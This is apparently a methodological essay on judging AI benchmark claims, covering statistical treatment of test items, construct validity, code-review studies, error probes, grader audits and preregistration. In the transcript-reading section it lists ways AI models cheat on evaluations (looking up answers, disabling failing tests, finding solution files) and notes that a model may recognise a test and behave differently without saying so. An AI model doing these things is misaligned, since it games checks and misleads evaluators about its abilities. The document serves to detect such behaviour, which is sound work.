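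Statisticians call a factor "fixed" if the conclusions cover only the values tested, and "random" if those values stand for a larger population. The language-as-fixed-effect fallacy is to treat the words in an experiment as fixed in the calculation and then draw a conclusion about all words. This can make the actual error rate far higher than the nominal one, even when nobody has cherry-picked results. *More on the language-as-fixed-effect fallacy*, by Forster and Dickinson, reports simulations of tests that ignored the variation between either items or people. In extreme cases, these tests produced false positives at ten or more times the intended rate. At that rate, a test with a nominal error rate of 5% would find an effect at least half the time when there is no real effect.

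Ball and colleagues showed how easily AI evaluators can make the same mistake. They asked GPT-4 how many times a word appeared in a list made up of two repeated words, using 500 random lists for each condition.

| Condition | 10 words in list | 20 words in list |
|---|---|---|
| "Mango" and "peach", equally likely | 89.0% | 48.2% |
| "Airedale" and "aspidistra" instead | 91.2% | 29.6% |
| "Mango" more common than "peach" | 70.2% | 30.8% |
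| Same fruit, with the list before the question | 96.6% | 76.2% |

An evaluator who ran only the first condition with 20 words would report that GPT-4 counts correctly 48% of the time, with a margin of error of about 4 points. The results for the other conditions fall far outside that margin. An evaluator who compared the two pairs of words only on short lists would have found no significant difference and might have concluded that the choice of words didn't matter. GPT-4 is long out of date, so these rates don't show how well current models count, but an evaluator can make the same error with any model.

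*The stimuli-as-fixed-effect fallacy*, on R-bloggers, points out that treating items as fixed is not always wrong. Replying to Clark's followers, Raaijmakers and Schrijnemakers (1999) argued in *How to deal with `the language-as-fixed-effect fallacy'* that experimenters can control the variation between items by matching or counterbalancing them. Coleman's experimenters could have matched each noun with a verb of similar length and frequency. A paired comparison of two AI models is already matched in this way. Matching does not help if the whole set of items favors one model more than the work it is supposed to represent does.

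### Which factors to treat as random

Whether to treat the tasks as standing for the ability should depend on the claim. *How many prompts, models, and runs?* (2026), a guide to using language models as raters, advises researchers to treat the models as random if they want to draw conclusions about capable language models in general. Similarly, *AI for Games in the Foundation Model Era* (2026) says researchers need new games or projects, not just repeated answers, to test whether a result holds more widely.

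In *Computer Use at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice*, D'Oro, Silwal and colleagues (2026) measured how much this choice matters for agents that operate phone apps. Their benchmark, DigiWorld, has 15 apps and 387 task templates, and varies the data, appearance and starting screen. In simulations based on its results, 95% intervals that accounted only for random variation between repeated attempts contained the true score 17% of the time. Also accounting for variation between these set-ups raised this to 56%, and including variation between task templates as well raised it to 95%.

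D'Oro and colleagues treated the 15 apps as fixed because they had chosen them deliberately. Their intervals are therefore right for claims about those apps but too narrow for claims about phone apps in general.

*L2-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for language teaching, assumes that its 1,000 tasks are draws from a "hypothetical super-population" of such tasks. Differences between tasks account for 85–92% of the variance in its scores, so running each task more often would add little precision. Nobody drew the tasks from a list of what language teachers do, so the interval around a score applies to whatever population would produce tasks like these. Readers have to judge separately how closely that population resembles real teaching.

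The mixed models described earlier offer a partial remedy. *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest* (2026) describes how research on language adopted them in response to Clark. *DEPART* (2026) applies one to results from seven AI models across about 18 benchmarks and 54 languages, with terms for AI models that are unusually good or bad at a particular language or benchmark. But no statistical model can estimate performance on a kind of task unlike any in the data.

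### Construct validity

Construct validity is the degree to which a test measures the ability it is said to measure. A test can lack it by leaving out part of the ability or by rewarding something else. D'Oro and colleagues found an extreme case of the second problem when they recorded the clicks and keystrokes from an AI model's successful attempts and wrote a small script that repeated them without reading the screen.

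| Benchmark | AI model | Script |
|---|---|---|
| OSWorld | 70.6% | 71.1% |
| MobileWorld | 32.7% | 41.5% |
| DigiWorld | 45.7% | 6.9% |

The script could beat the model it copied because the first two benchmarks start each task from the same screen every time, and the script needed only one success per task from several attempts. The model may well have read the screen, but its score on those benchmarks can't show that it did, because a program that knew the right clicks would score as well without reading it.

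Most failures of validity are harder to spot. In 1959 the psychologists Donald Campbell and Donald Fiske proposed looking for them by checking how tests correlate with one another. Two measures of the same ability should agree closely (convergent validity), and they should agree less with measures of other abilities (discriminant validity). If a new reasoning test ranks people the same way a vocabulary test does, it may be measuring vocabulary.

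Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, adapted both checks to 56 benchmarks, 17 of capabilities and 39 of safety, using 53 models. They labelled each benchmark with a concept, such as reasoning or bias, based on its makers' description. They removed eight benchmarks that barely separated the models or had formatting problems, and compared how the remaining 48 ranked the models.

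Capability benchmarks passed the convergent test but mostly failed the discriminant one. Pairs of reasoning benchmarks tended to rank the models similarly, but so did pairs with one reasoning and one knowledge benchmark. Only summarisation ranked the models differently. Answers to individual items showed the same pattern. Desai and colleagues predicted whether each answer was correct, first with one ability estimate for both benchmarks in a pair and then with a separate estimate for each. They measured accuracy by AUC, the chance that a prediction ranks a random correct answer above a random wrong one. Separate estimates improved AUC by 0.011 for pairs with one reasoning and one knowledge benchmark, less than the 0.016 for two reasoning benchmarks.

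The result from Desai and colleagues means that a developer can't cite a high score on a "reasoning" benchmark as evidence of reasoning in particular. It doesn't prove that reasoning and knowledge are the same ability. Scores for the two could correlate because newer AI models tend to be better at almost everything, just as children's shoe sizes correlate with their vocabularies because both increase with age. Desai and colleagues acknowledge that they did not remove the effect of general ability.

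By contrast, safety benchmarks labelled as tests of refusal, bias or unsafe content detection often correlated weakly with others that had the same label, and some correlations were negative. Their makers may have had different but reasonable ideas of what the concept covers, so weak correlations don't prove that the benchmarks were badly designed. Readers still need to know which definition of bias a benchmark uses before drawing conclusions about bias from it.

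The scoring method also mattered. Desai and colleagues estimated how well a shared concept and a shared format each predicted agreement between two benchmarks. The formats were multiple choice, free answers matched to a key, and free answers graded by an AI model. Format had about twice the effect of concept, but the benchmarks were not designed to test every concept in every format, so the analysis cannot completely separate the two.

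The clearest failure is BBQ, a test of social bias. One item mentions that Maria and John often go to the gym and asks who is strong. The right answer is that the passage doesn't give enough information to tell. A biased model might answer "John", but so might a model that reasons badly. Rankings by BBQ accuracy correlated more strongly with reasoning benchmarks than with other bias benchmarks; the correlation was 0.15 higher on average (95% interval 0.07 to 0.23). Desai and colleagues add that BBQ accuracy is often the only bias result in recent commercial releases, so a developer could present better reasoning as lower bias.

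Tests of over-refusal, which check whether a model declines harmless requests, did well because they were clearly distinct from tests of refusal. Estimating the abilities separately improved AUC by 0.062 for pairs of one over-refusal test and one refusal test, more than for any other combination of concepts.

### When two tests of validity disagree

A benchmark of paid professional work might seem more likely than an academic one to measure something new. In *One Capability or Many?*, Zhu (2026) examined four such "economic" benchmarks and eight others, using 96 model configurations with scores on all 12. Zhu fixed four hypotheses and their thresholds before the analysis and reported the two that failed.

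The structural test used factor analysis, a method for finding a few hidden quantities that could explain why scores rise and fall together. Each factor has an eigenvalue, roughly the number of benchmarks' worth of variation it accounts for. Zhu kept a factor only if its eigenvalue was larger than 95% of those from random data of the same size. The first factor's eigenvalue was 9.53, above its threshold of 1.79, but the second's was 0.91, below its threshold of 1.57. Only one factor passed, so the economic benchmarks did not form a factor of their own.

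Release date accounted for about half of the variation in that main factor, so Zhu removed the release-date trend from every benchmark and repeated the analysis. Again, only one factor passed.

The predictive test hid one economic benchmark at a time and predicted its scores from the other 11. The average of those 11 explained 77% of the variation in the hidden scores. Three factors calculated from the same benchmarks explained 81%. The interval for the improvement excluded zero, so by this test a single index of ability leaves out some information that helps predict scores.

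Both results can be right, because a small improvement in prediction can be measurable even if no separate factor is large enough to stand out from the noise in 96 configurations. The predictive result does not show that economic work requires a special ability. On average, the three factors improved predictions of the other eight benchmarks slightly more than predictions of the four economic ones, and when Zhu hid one economic benchmark, the other three economic benchmarks remained among the predictors.

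The predictive result is also the less secure of the two, because it depended on the prediction method, which the plan had not specified. Three factors predicted better than the single average on all four economic benchmarks with both linear methods, but the single average predicted better with two methods based on decision trees. Zhu reasonably gave priority to the linear result because those methods had smaller errors, but made this choice after seeing the data. Zhu recommends that benchmark makers run both tests and specify which one a claim of validity depends on.

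### Rating what each task demands

The factors found in such studies depend on which models and benchmarks researchers include, and earlier studies of language models found between one and eight factors. *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* describes a method that starts from the tasks. The researchers wrote 18 rubrics for what an item can demand, including logical reasoning, knowledge of natural sciences, and how unusual the item is. Each rubric rates demand from 0 (none) to 5 or more. GPT-4o applied the rubrics to 16,108 items from 63 tasks, and its ratings agreed well with those of a five-person panel (average correlation 0.86).

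The ratings show what a benchmark tests. A civil service examination meant to measure logical reasoning also made considerable demands on most of the other scales, so a model could fail it for many reasons. Three benchmarks of reasoning about time covered only a narrow range of difficulty, so they could not distinguish models well.

The researchers measure a model's ability on one scale using the items on which no other demand is higher. They plot the model's success rate at each level and fit an S-shaped curve. The ability is the level at which the model succeeds half the time. Llama-3.1-405B had an ability of 4.3 in natural sciences and solved 62% of the items used to measure that ability. Adding many copies of the hardest items could lower the percentage to below 40%, but the ability would still be 4.3 because the success rate at each level would not change.

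The same ratings can predict results on new items. Suppose a model's abilities on four scales are 1, 2, 4 and 2, and an item demands 0, 4, 1 and 0. The model will probably fail, because the item demands 4 on the second scale and the model has only 2. For their main predictions, the researchers trained a separate program for each model on its past successes and failures. They compared these programs with a language model fine-tuned to predict success from the text of the question, and with a simpler program that used numerical summaries of the words. The figures are average AUCs for 15 models, weighted toward the stronger ones.

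| Items to predict | Demand ratings | Fine-tuned language model | Word summaries |
|---|---|---|---|
| New items from familiar tasks | 0.84 | 0.84 | 0.81 |
| Items from new tasks | 0.81 | 0.79 | 0.74 |

A model's average score would give every item the same chance of success, which yields an AUC of 0.5. On entirely new benchmarks, the demand ratings' AUC fell to 0.75, while the other two methods got much worse. The predicted probabilities remained fairly accurate, with a typical error of about 4 points.

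These results are good evidence that describing what tasks demand helps predict performance on unfamiliar ones. The advantage on new tasks was modest, though, and the strongest model tested, OpenAI's o1, is now old. o1 already succeeded on many items at the top of the scale, so newer models will need harder items. The ratings covered only text, and few items involved understanding other people's beliefs and intentions.

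### Passing the tests and getting code accepted

All these checks compare benchmarks with other benchmarks. The most direct check of a claim about real work is to give a model's output to the people who would use it. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, has done this twice for software.

In METR's *Research Update* (2025), an agent using Claude 3.7 Sonnet attempted 18 real tasks from two large open-source projects. It passed the projects' automated tests 38% of the time, plus or minus 19 percentage points. METR staff reviewed 15 of its solutions and judged that none was ready to use. Four of the 15 had passed the tests, but all four lacked adequate tests of their own and most lacked proper documentation. The reviewers estimated that those four each needed about 26 more minutes of work, on tasks that had taken people 1.3 hours on average.

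Four solutions are too few to estimate an acceptance rate. If half of all passing solutions were acceptable, a reviewer would still reject four in a row about 6% of the time. METR (2026) therefore ran a larger study using SWE-bench Verified. Four maintainers, the people who decide which changes a project accepts, reviewed 296 solutions written by five AI models without knowing who had written them. They also reviewed 47 human solutions that the projects had accepted.

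The maintainers approved only 68% of the human solutions, so some of their rejections were a matter of taste. METR adjusted for this by dividing each approval rate by 0.68, which turns 34% into 50%. The models' adjusted approval rates were still about 24 points lower than their benchmark scores, with a standard error of 2.7 points. The maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the solutions that passed the tests. Some had poor style, but others failed to fix the problem or broke other code.

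The standard error treats the maintainers and their three projects as fixed and ignores the uncertainty in the 68%. With 47 human solutions, that figure has a margin of error of about 13 points, so an adjusted rate of 50% could be anywhere from 42% to 62%. The gap appeared in all three projects, so it is unlikely to be peculiar to one. METR also found that approval rates rose more slowly than benchmark scores, but this result is weaker and largely disappeared when METR included only models that were the best available at their release.

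Neither study shows that the models were incapable of writing acceptable code. The agents had one attempt and no feedback, whereas human developers usually revise their work after review. METR thinks better prompts could fix many of the problems. The newest model it tested was Claude Sonnet 4.5, so the gap may differ for current models.

Automated tests can also make a model look worse than it is. OpenAI points out that they are written to check one particular change, so they can reject other valid solutions. This was rare in a small METR check of SWE-bench Verified, where only one of 27 problems had a solution that failed the tests but that maintainers approved. Errors that overstate and understate ability may not cancel out, and their balance can differ between benchmarks.

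### Prediction without a theory

Some evaluators argue that they don't need to know what a benchmark measures as long as it predicts what they care about. The evidence partly supports them. A simple average of scores on 11 benchmarks explained 77% of the variation in scores on a twelfth. The fine-tuned language model predicted success on familiar tasks as well as the demand ratings did, without using any description of abilities. METR also still considers benchmarks useful for comparing models.

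Prediction alone is enough when the evaluator can observe the outcome and future tasks come from the same source as past ones. Suppose a firm wants to know what share of an agent's software repairs its reviewers will accept. It can draw 300 recent requests at random, run the agent on them and count the acceptances. If the reviewers accept 60%, the margin of error is about 5.5 percentage points, and the firm can use the 60% figure without deciding whether the agent "can program". It should repeat the test when it changes the agent or starts a different kind of project.

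A public benchmark can serve the same purpose if someone has checked how its scores relate to the outcome. If the firm used METR's results to halve every SWE-bench Verified score, it would probably overrate GPT-5, because METR found that GPT-5's code quality was substantially worse than that of the Anthropic models. The relationship can also weaken if developers start training their models to pass the tests, since scores could then rise without any improvement in the qualities that reviewers want.

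When nobody has yet given the model a certain kind of work, the firm has no outcomes to check. It has to predict how the model will do from what the work demands and how the model has done on tasks with similar demands. AUC fell from 0.84 on familiar tasks to 0.75 on new benchmarks, which suggests that such predictions will be useful but noticeably less reliable.

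## Design tests that would expose a false claim

A benchmark is rarely a severe test on its own, because systems without the claimed ability can often score just as high. An evaluator can make the testing more severe by adding error probes, which are tests that each target one specific way a score could mislead. For each probe, the evaluator names a rival explanation of the high score, finds a test whose result should differ depending on whether that explanation is right or the system has the ability, and estimates how often that test gives the wrong answer.

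| Rival explanation | Error probe | Result if the rival is right |
|---|---|---|
| The model recalls the answers | Use new or rewritten items | The score falls |
| Clues in the items give the answers away | Remove the information needed to solve them | The score stays above chance |
| The grader rewards inaction | Submit an agent that does nothing | The agent passes some tasks |
| The test cannot separate skilled from unskilled systems | Run systems known to have or lack the ability | Their scores are similar |
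| The model cheated | Read transcripts of successful attempts | Some of them show the trick |
| The answer key or grading code is wrong | Audit it, and submit answers known to be right or wrong | Some grades are wrong |

Evaluators often don't estimate how often a probe gives the wrong result. A probe adds little evidence if most systems that rely on shortcuts would pass it, and it will wrongly count against good models if competent systems often fail it.

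### What passing two tests supports

Suppose a model passes a mathematics test by scoring above a preset threshold. It may have used a shortcut, such as matching each problem to a familiar template. Systems that use the shortcut pass this test 90% of the time. The evaluator then alters the problems so that the template usually gives a wrong answer. Shortcut systems pass the altered test 20% of the time, and competent systems pass it 95%.

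Passing the original test is almost no evidence against the shortcut, because a shortcut system would fail it only 10% of the time. The altered test is much more severe, because a shortcut system would fail it 80% of the time. A competent system is 4.75 times as likely as a shortcut system to pass the altered test (95/20). A failure is even more informative, because a shortcut system is 16 times as likely as a competent one to fail (80/5).

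If the two test results are independent, a shortcut system passes both 18% of the time (0.9 × 0.2). Even if they are dependent, the figure is between 10% and 20%, so the original test never adds much.

Dependence matters more when the evaluator adds a second altered test that shortcut systems also pass 20% of the time. If the two tests are independent, a shortcut system passes both only 4% of the time. If their results have a correlation of 0.5, it passes both 12% of the time. If it always passes both or neither, it passes both 20% of the time, and the second test adds nothing. Two tests that both change the numbers in the problems would probably be highly dependent. A better second test might swap what each problem gives and what it asks for, since a template that works with new numbers could still fail on that test.

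A model that passes both the original and altered tests probably doesn't rely on this shortcut. But a lenient grader could still explain its scores on both.

The 20% is an estimate. If the evaluator ran 20 systems built to use the shortcut and four passed the altered test, the true rate could be anywhere from 8% to 42%. At 42%, a competent system would be only 2.3 times as likely as a shortcut system to pass.

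### New and rewritten items

A computer can generate items that no model has seen. *BeyondBench* (Srivastava, Hussain and colleagues, 2025) did this for 44 kinds of task, from arithmetic to Sudoku, and tested 101 models. Software checks each problem and accepts any valid answer. It also avoids problems whose solutions would exceed a model's output limit. The Tower of Hanoi puzzle, for example, takes 2ⁿ − 1 moves with n disks, so eight disks require 255 moves and about 3,060 tokens. On the hardest group of tasks, Gemini 2.5 Pro averaged 56%, Qwen2.5-72B 33% and Llama-3.3-70B 27%.

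Srivastava and colleagues count more than 10¹⁵ combinations of settings and random seeds for each task. They calculate that a training set of almost 10¹² problems would have less than a 1 in 1,000 chance of containing a given new problem. The calculation covers only exact copies. They regard learning a general method from similar problems as genuine learning, which is reasonable for a claim about that kind of puzzle but less so for a claim about reasoning in general.

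A task can also have far more seeds than different problems. One of the 44 tasks is to place queens on a chessboard 4 to 12 squares wide so that none attacks another. Without the optional extra constraints, there are only nine such puzzles, and a model may have seen published solutions to all of them.

A model may score lower on new test items because it memorized the old ones or because the new ones are harder. To separate these causes, the evaluator can rewrite existing items, as GSM-Symbolic does for school mathematics, and test both versions on the model and on other models that cannot have seen the originals. If the model's score falls by 8 points on the rewritten items and the other models' scores fall by 6, memorization probably explains only about 2 points of the drop.

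Removing a tool is a similar test. In *BeyondBench*, GPT-5's overall accuracy was 16.81% lower without tools, and GPT-5-nano's was 43.95% lower. The scores with tools are evidence about the model and its tools together, and much of GPT-5-nano's success depended on the tools.

### Inputs with information removed

Evaluators can also make the items impossible to solve properly and check whether the model still gets them right. On a multiple-choice test with four options per question, for example, they can delete the questions and show only the options. On 500 items, a model guessing at random would average 25% and score above 29% only about 2% of the time.

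Suppose the model scores 40% without seeing the questions. If it reliably gets a share k of the items right and picks at random among four options for the rest, then k + (1 − k)/4 = 0.40, so k is 20%. The model could be using clues in the options, such as a correct answer that is longer than the others, or it could have memorised the items. Running the same test on a model that finished training before the benchmark came out would help separate these explanations, because that model could use the clues but could not have memorised the items.

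Such clues have appeared in tests of language inference, in which a model reads two sentences and decides whether the second follows from the first. In 2018, researchers found that the people paid to write items for two popular tests had left systematic patterns in them, according to *Automated Benchmark Auditing for AI Agents and Large Language Models* (Wang, Bianchi and colleagues, 2026). An evaluator can look for such patterns by hiding the first sentence and checking whether the model still does better than chance.

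If a model scores high on the reduced items, the benchmark cannot distinguish using the clues from solving the items properly, at least on the items the clues give away. The high score doesn't prove that the model used the clues when it had all the information.

### Agents that do nothing and other controls

In some agent tasks, the correct outcome is that nothing changes. If a customer asks for a refund that the rules don't allow, the agent should leave the database alone. A grader that checks only the database would pass an agent that did nothing at all.

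Suppose a do-nothing agent passes 30% of a benchmark's tasks and a real agent passes 65%. If the real agent passed every task that the do-nothing agent did, it also passed 50% of the remaining tasks (35 of every 70). That 50% is better evidence of the real agent's ability to take the right action than the 65% is. The tasks that the do-nothing agent passed may still be worth keeping, because an agent should be able to refuse an invalid request, but the grader needs to check that the agent understood and answered the customer.

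*How to Create a Benchmark* (Steunebrink, 2026) reports that audits have frequently found incomplete graders and test software that agents can exploit. It recommends including control submissions in quality checks on agent benchmarks. A control is a system or answer whose ability or correctness the evaluator already knows. The script that repeated an AI model's clicks without looking at the screen was one such control. It did as well as the model on OSWorld but failed nearly all of DigiWorld's tasks, so a high score on DigiWorld is much better evidence that a model can read a screen than a high score on OSWorld.

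Controls that have the ability being tested are just as useful. METR included human solutions in its code review. Without them, it would have counted some rejections against the AI models that were due to the maintainers' tastes.

An evaluator needs many controls to show that a test rarely passes systems that lack the ability. If 20 such systems all fail, their true pass rate could still be as high as 14%. The evaluator would need 59 failures and no passes to show that the rate is below 5%. These figures assume the systems are independent, so 59 versions of one model would provide much weaker evidence.

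### Reading transcripts

A transcript records what a model wrote and did during a test. NIST advises evaluators to review transcripts for cheating. *Best Practice*, a guide from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science (public bodies in nine countries and the European Union), lists tricks to look for. A model may search for the answers online, disable tests that its code fails, or find solution files left in the test environment.

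The guide advises evaluators to pay particular attention to failed and unusual attempts, which is a good way to find bugs that lower a score. An evaluator who doubts a high score should also read a random sample of successful attempts. If the model cheated in 5% of its successes, reading 20 of them gives a 64% chance of finding at least one case, and reading 60 gives a 95% chance.

On large benchmarks, evaluators can use another AI model to scan the transcripts, but they should check a sample of its judgements against human judgements. Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026) describes an AI auditor that checked agents' transcripts against set rules on τ-bench, a customer service benchmark. The most common violation was charging or refunding the wrong amount, which readers could not have learned from the overall scores.

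A transcript that shows no sign of a problem is weaker evidence than one that does, because a model may not write down everything that influences its answer. For example, it may recognise a test and behave differently without mentioning the test.

### Audits of answer keys and grading code

Wang and colleagues built an AI auditor that inspects benchmarks one task at a time. One agent collects the task's instructions, environment files, answer key and grading code. A second agent looks for unclear instructions, an environment that conflicts with the task, and grading that rejects good answers or accepts bad ones. It rates each fault as minor or major, cites the file that contains the evidence and suggests a repair.

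The auditor examined 34,285 tasks from 168 benchmarks. It reported major faults in 25.7% of the tasks and only minor ones in another 15.1%. The share with major faults was lowest in mathematics, at 13.2%, and coding, at 14.1%. It was 41.5% in medicine and 42.2% in safety, where benchmarks often use more complicated grading.

These are the auditor's judgements, so its error rates matter. Wang and colleagues compared its findings with faults that others had already identified in three benchmarks. The table uses their stricter standard for a match.

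| Benchmark | Known faults | Known faults it found | Findings that matched a known fault |
|---|---|---|---|
| Terminal-Bench 2 | 21 | 67% | 58% |
| BixBench | 24 | 63% | 50% |
| ScienceAgentBench | 12 | 83% | 41% |

A rough estimate of the true rate is 25.7% multiplied by the share of findings that matched known faults, then divided by the share of known faults that the auditor found. This gives between 13% and 22%, depending on which benchmark's figures are used. The estimate could be too low, because some unmatched findings were real faults that nobody had listed. It is also uncertain because the auditor in the large audit used a newer model and read only the task files, whereas it also had records of agents' attempts when it checked Terminal-Bench 2.

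Removing the faulty tasks changed rankings and raised average performance by 9.9% on SWE-bench Verified and 9.6% on Terminal-Bench 2. This suggests the faults mostly made models look worse than they were. But scores would also rise if the auditor had mistaken some very hard tasks for broken ones. Repairing the faulty tasks and rerunning the models would be a better test than deleting the tasks.

Stanford HAI's *Squashing 'Fantastic Bugs'* (2025) describes how Sanmi Koyejo, Sang Truong and their colleagues at Stanford used statistics to find benchmark questions that an unusually large number of models got wrong. An AI model then assessed those questions and explained which ones people should review. Across nine benchmarks, 84% of the flagged questions had demonstrable faults. For one question, the grader accepted "$5" but rejected "$5.00" and "5 dollars". After corrections to one benchmark,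 DeepSeek-R1 rose from third-lowest to second place.

The 84% doesn't show how many faulty questions the method missed. Searching for questions that models get wrong is also unlikely to reveal a grader that accepts bad answers, and that fault matters more when checking a claim of high ability.

An evaluator can check a grader for errors by submitting answers known to be right or wrong. Suppose the grader accepts 95% of correct answers and 8% of plausible wrong ones, and a model scores 79%. If the model's true success rate is t, then 0.95t + 0.08(1 − t) = 0.79, so t is about 82%. The grader's mistakes lower this model's score slightly, but they could raise a weaker model's score because the grader would have more wrong answers to accept.

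Grading errors can distort other measurements even more than they distort accuracy. When the Princeton researchers removed τ-bench tasks with known grading errors, almost all the agents scored better at predicting their own success. Some had seemed overconfident only because their correct answers were marked wrong.

### A falsification test for discriminant validity

Discriminant validity requires that a test not measure something other than what it is meant to measure. *Falsifying Discriminant Validity of Predictive Algorithms* (Coston, 2026) turns this requirement into a hypothesis test and cites Mayo's account of severe testing. The method is for algorithms that give the probability of a yes-or-no outcome, but the reasoning can also apply to benchmarks.

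Coston's main example is an algorithm that predicts which applicants will succeed at law school. Success is hard to measure, so the school uses substitutes such as first-year grades. The rival explanation is that the algorithm is predicting something it should not, such as race, so the null hypothesis is that it predicts race at least as well as it predicts grades.

The evaluator uses part of the data to convert the algorithm's scores into probabilities, separately for each outcome. For each remaining applicant, the evaluator subtracts the error in predicting grades from the error in predicting race. A Wilcoxon signed-rank test, which ranks the differences by size and accounts for their signs, then shows whether the errors for race are significantly larger. If several measures substitute for success, the evaluator ranks the errors for each applicant and compares race's average rank with those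 that random shuffling would produce.

An algorithm that breaks the requirement should pass no more than 5% of the time. A failure is inconclusive, since the sample may have been too small. Coston uses Holm's correction when there are several algorithms or several things they should not predict. Evaluators should list every candidate algorithm before the first test, because otherwise they could keep adjusting one until it passed.

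On real law school data, the procedure established discriminant validity for gender but not for race. One of the models that did not pass was trained to hide race. Its predictions correlated less with race (0.10) than with grades and passing the bar exam (0.14 to 0.21), so someone who looked only at correlations might have approved it.

We may learn little about the model from that inconclusive result, however, because 93% of the people in the data were white. Giving everyone a 93% chance of being white produces an average squared error of only 0.065, even though it doesn't distinguish between individuals. Giving everyone a 50% chance of having above-median grades produces an error of 0.25. Converting scores into probabilities does not remove this difference, so a model could fail to pass even if it had no information about race. A fairer comparison would measure how much the model's predictions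 of each outcome improve on giving everyone the same probability.

For a benchmark that is supposed to measure reasoning, the null hypothesis would be that its scores predict success on knowledge tests at least as well as on other reasoning tests. Desai and colleagues found that reasoning and knowledge benchmarks ranked the 53 models they studied similarly, so researchers might be unable to reject this hypothesis for many current benchmarks.

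### A plan written before the run

Preregistration means writing down a study's methods and goals before collecting the data. For the model that scored 79% on 500 mathematics problems, a short plan could look like this:

| Part | Decision |
|---|---|
| Claim | Without tools, the model solves more than 70% of problems like these, and having seen the originals adds less than 5 points to its score |
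| Items | The 500 original problems, and a rewritten version of each with new numbers and names |
| Prompt rule | Choose the best of ten prompts on 100 other problems, then use it throughout |
| Runs | Four answers to each item, averaged before any other calculation |
| Controls | Correct answers, blank answers, and two older models that cannot have seen the originals |
| Transcripts | 60 successful answers chosen at random, to check that the working supports the answer |
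| Threshold | The 95% interval for the rewritten items is above 70%, and the interval for the drop in score is below 5 points |
| Refutation | Either interval is entirely on the wrong side of its limit |
| No conclusion | Any other result, or a failed check: over 1% of blank answers pass, under 98% of correct answers pass, the older models drop by over 2 points, or over three transcripts have unsupported answers |

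With a standard error of 1.8 points, the model would need to score at least 73.5% on the rewritten problems. A model with a true rate of 70% would reach that score about 2.5% of the time, and one with a true rate of 75% about 80% of the time. If the drop in score has a standard error of 1.5 points, the model passes when the drop is less than about 2 points. A drop of more than about 8 points would refute the claim.

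The model has to meet both thresholds, so the developer doesn't need to correct for running two tests. They would need to if passing either test were enough.

The test plan specifies which results would refute the claim and which would be inconclusive. Without that distinction, a developer could dismiss every bad result as inconclusive.

### How the plan compares with official guidance

NIST released the initial draft of NIST AI 800-2, its guide to automated benchmark evaluations, on 30 January 2026 and accepted comments until 31 March, according to its *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*. The agency does not appear to have published a final version by early December.

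The draft covers choosing benchmarks, running evaluations, and analysing and reporting results. Judging by the practices the Princeton researchers discuss, it overlaps with much of the plan above. It includes defining the objective first, accounting for uncertainty from both the choice of items and randomness in the answers, and qualifying claims. It treats sharing transcripts as an emerging practice.

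The Princeton researchers want stronger advice on repeated runs. They say the draft treats the number of attempts per item mainly as a tradeoff between cost and uncertainty, but they consider repeated attempts essential. Two agents that each succeed 70% of the time can differ greatly in usefulness if one always fails the same tasks and the other fails unpredictably. The researchers gave each agent five attempts per task. The plan above uses four, which is enough for its claim about average success but would give only a rough idea of how consistent the model is on any one problem.

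The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science completed its guide in July 2026. The AI Security Institute's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) describes it as the network's first. The guide builds on the NIST draft and is mainly for outside evaluators who use existing benchmarks.

It calls preregistration best practice, but only in its glossary, which defines the term to include approving the experiments and draft reports before work on the model begins. The main text treats interpreting results as out of scope, so evaluators get no advice on which results should count against a claim.

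The guide recommends using a few items for exploration, 70–80% for tuning prompts and settings, and 20–30% for the reported score. For a benchmark of 500 items, this would leave only 100 to 150 for the final test. A score of 79% would then have a standard error of 3.3 to 4.1 points, compared with 1.8 for all 500. The guide calls these percentages a rule of thumb and says that the number of items in the exploration and tuning sets usually matters, not their share of the benchmark. The plan above avoids shrinking the final test by choosing the prompt on 100 other problems.

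### Rivals that nobody has listed

Nobody can list every rival explanation of a high score, and probes for known shortcuts may fail to expose an unknown one. Suppose an evaluator initially gives a 50% chance to real ability, 15% to each of three known shortcuts and 5% to an unknown shortcut. The evaluator runs one probe for each known shortcut. A system has a 20% chance of passing the probe aimed at the shortcut it uses and a 95% chance of passing any other probe.

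If the model passes all three, the chance of real ability rises to 78%, and the combined chance of the known shortcuts falls from 45% to 15%. The chance of an unknown shortcut rises from 5% to 8%. Real ability was ten times as likely as an unknown shortcut before the tests, and it is still ten times as likely afterwards. (Mayo would object to these starting probabilities, but would agree that the probes have not tested for the unknown shortcut.)

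The objection is therefore a good reason to limit the claim to the errors the evaluator tested for, but the probes are still worth running because they cut the probability of a known shortcut by two-thirds. Evaluators can also use broader tests that don't require a list. Reading random transcripts can reveal an unexpected trick, and a developer's rivals have a strong incentive to suggest explanations the developer overlooked. Giving the model new work from the people who would use it can expose a weakness even if nobody can explain the cause.

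### Whether fixed plans are too slow

Developers release models so often that a long approval process could finish after the model is out of date. Hardt's objection that preregistration restricts modern data analysis too much also partly applies here. Evaluators often discover problems only after they start, such as a grader that rejects a valid format or a time limit that is too short.

But a plan like the one above fits on a page, and a developer can reuse most of it for the next model. Small trial runs on separate items will reveal many technical problems before the final test. If a problem appears later, the evaluator can fix it, record and explain the change, and apply it to every model. If the results prompted the change, the evaluator should test the new version on fresh items.

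Developers can still explore without a fixed plan. Someone choosing between two prompts for internal use can try whatever seems promising, because a mistake is easy to reverse. A plan is worth the delay when the developer wants other people to rely on the result.

The cost of the probes is a more serious difficulty, and the network's guide says it is still an open question what evaluators with little money should do first. Submitting blank answers and known correct ones takes little computing time and can reveal a broken grader before anyone pays for a full run. Reading 60 successful transcripts is also affordable for most benchmarks. Rewriting 500 problems and checking that the new versions are as hard as the originals takes much longer, so an evaluator with a small budget could rewrite 100 at random. That would be enough to detect a drop of 20 points but would often miss a drop of 5.

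## Judge a claim that a model cannot do something

A claim that a model cannot do something needs the same kind of support as a claim that it can. A failure is evidence of inability only if a model with the ability would probably have succeeded. Suppose models that can do a task succeed 90% of the time, and models that cannot succeed by luck 5% of the time. A model without the ability is then 9.5 times as likely to fail as a model with it (95% versus 10%). But if the task is impossible, or needs a longer answer than the model is allowed to write, both kinds of model always fail, so a failure is not evidence either way.

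### The GSM-Symbolic study

In the best-known example of this problem, Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues at Apple (*GSM-Symbolic*, 2024) turned 100 school mathematics problems from GSM8K into templates with blanks for names and numbers. They filled in each template 50 times to make 50 new sets of 100 problems, and tested 25 models. They reasoned that a model that could really solve a problem should still solve it with different names and numbers.

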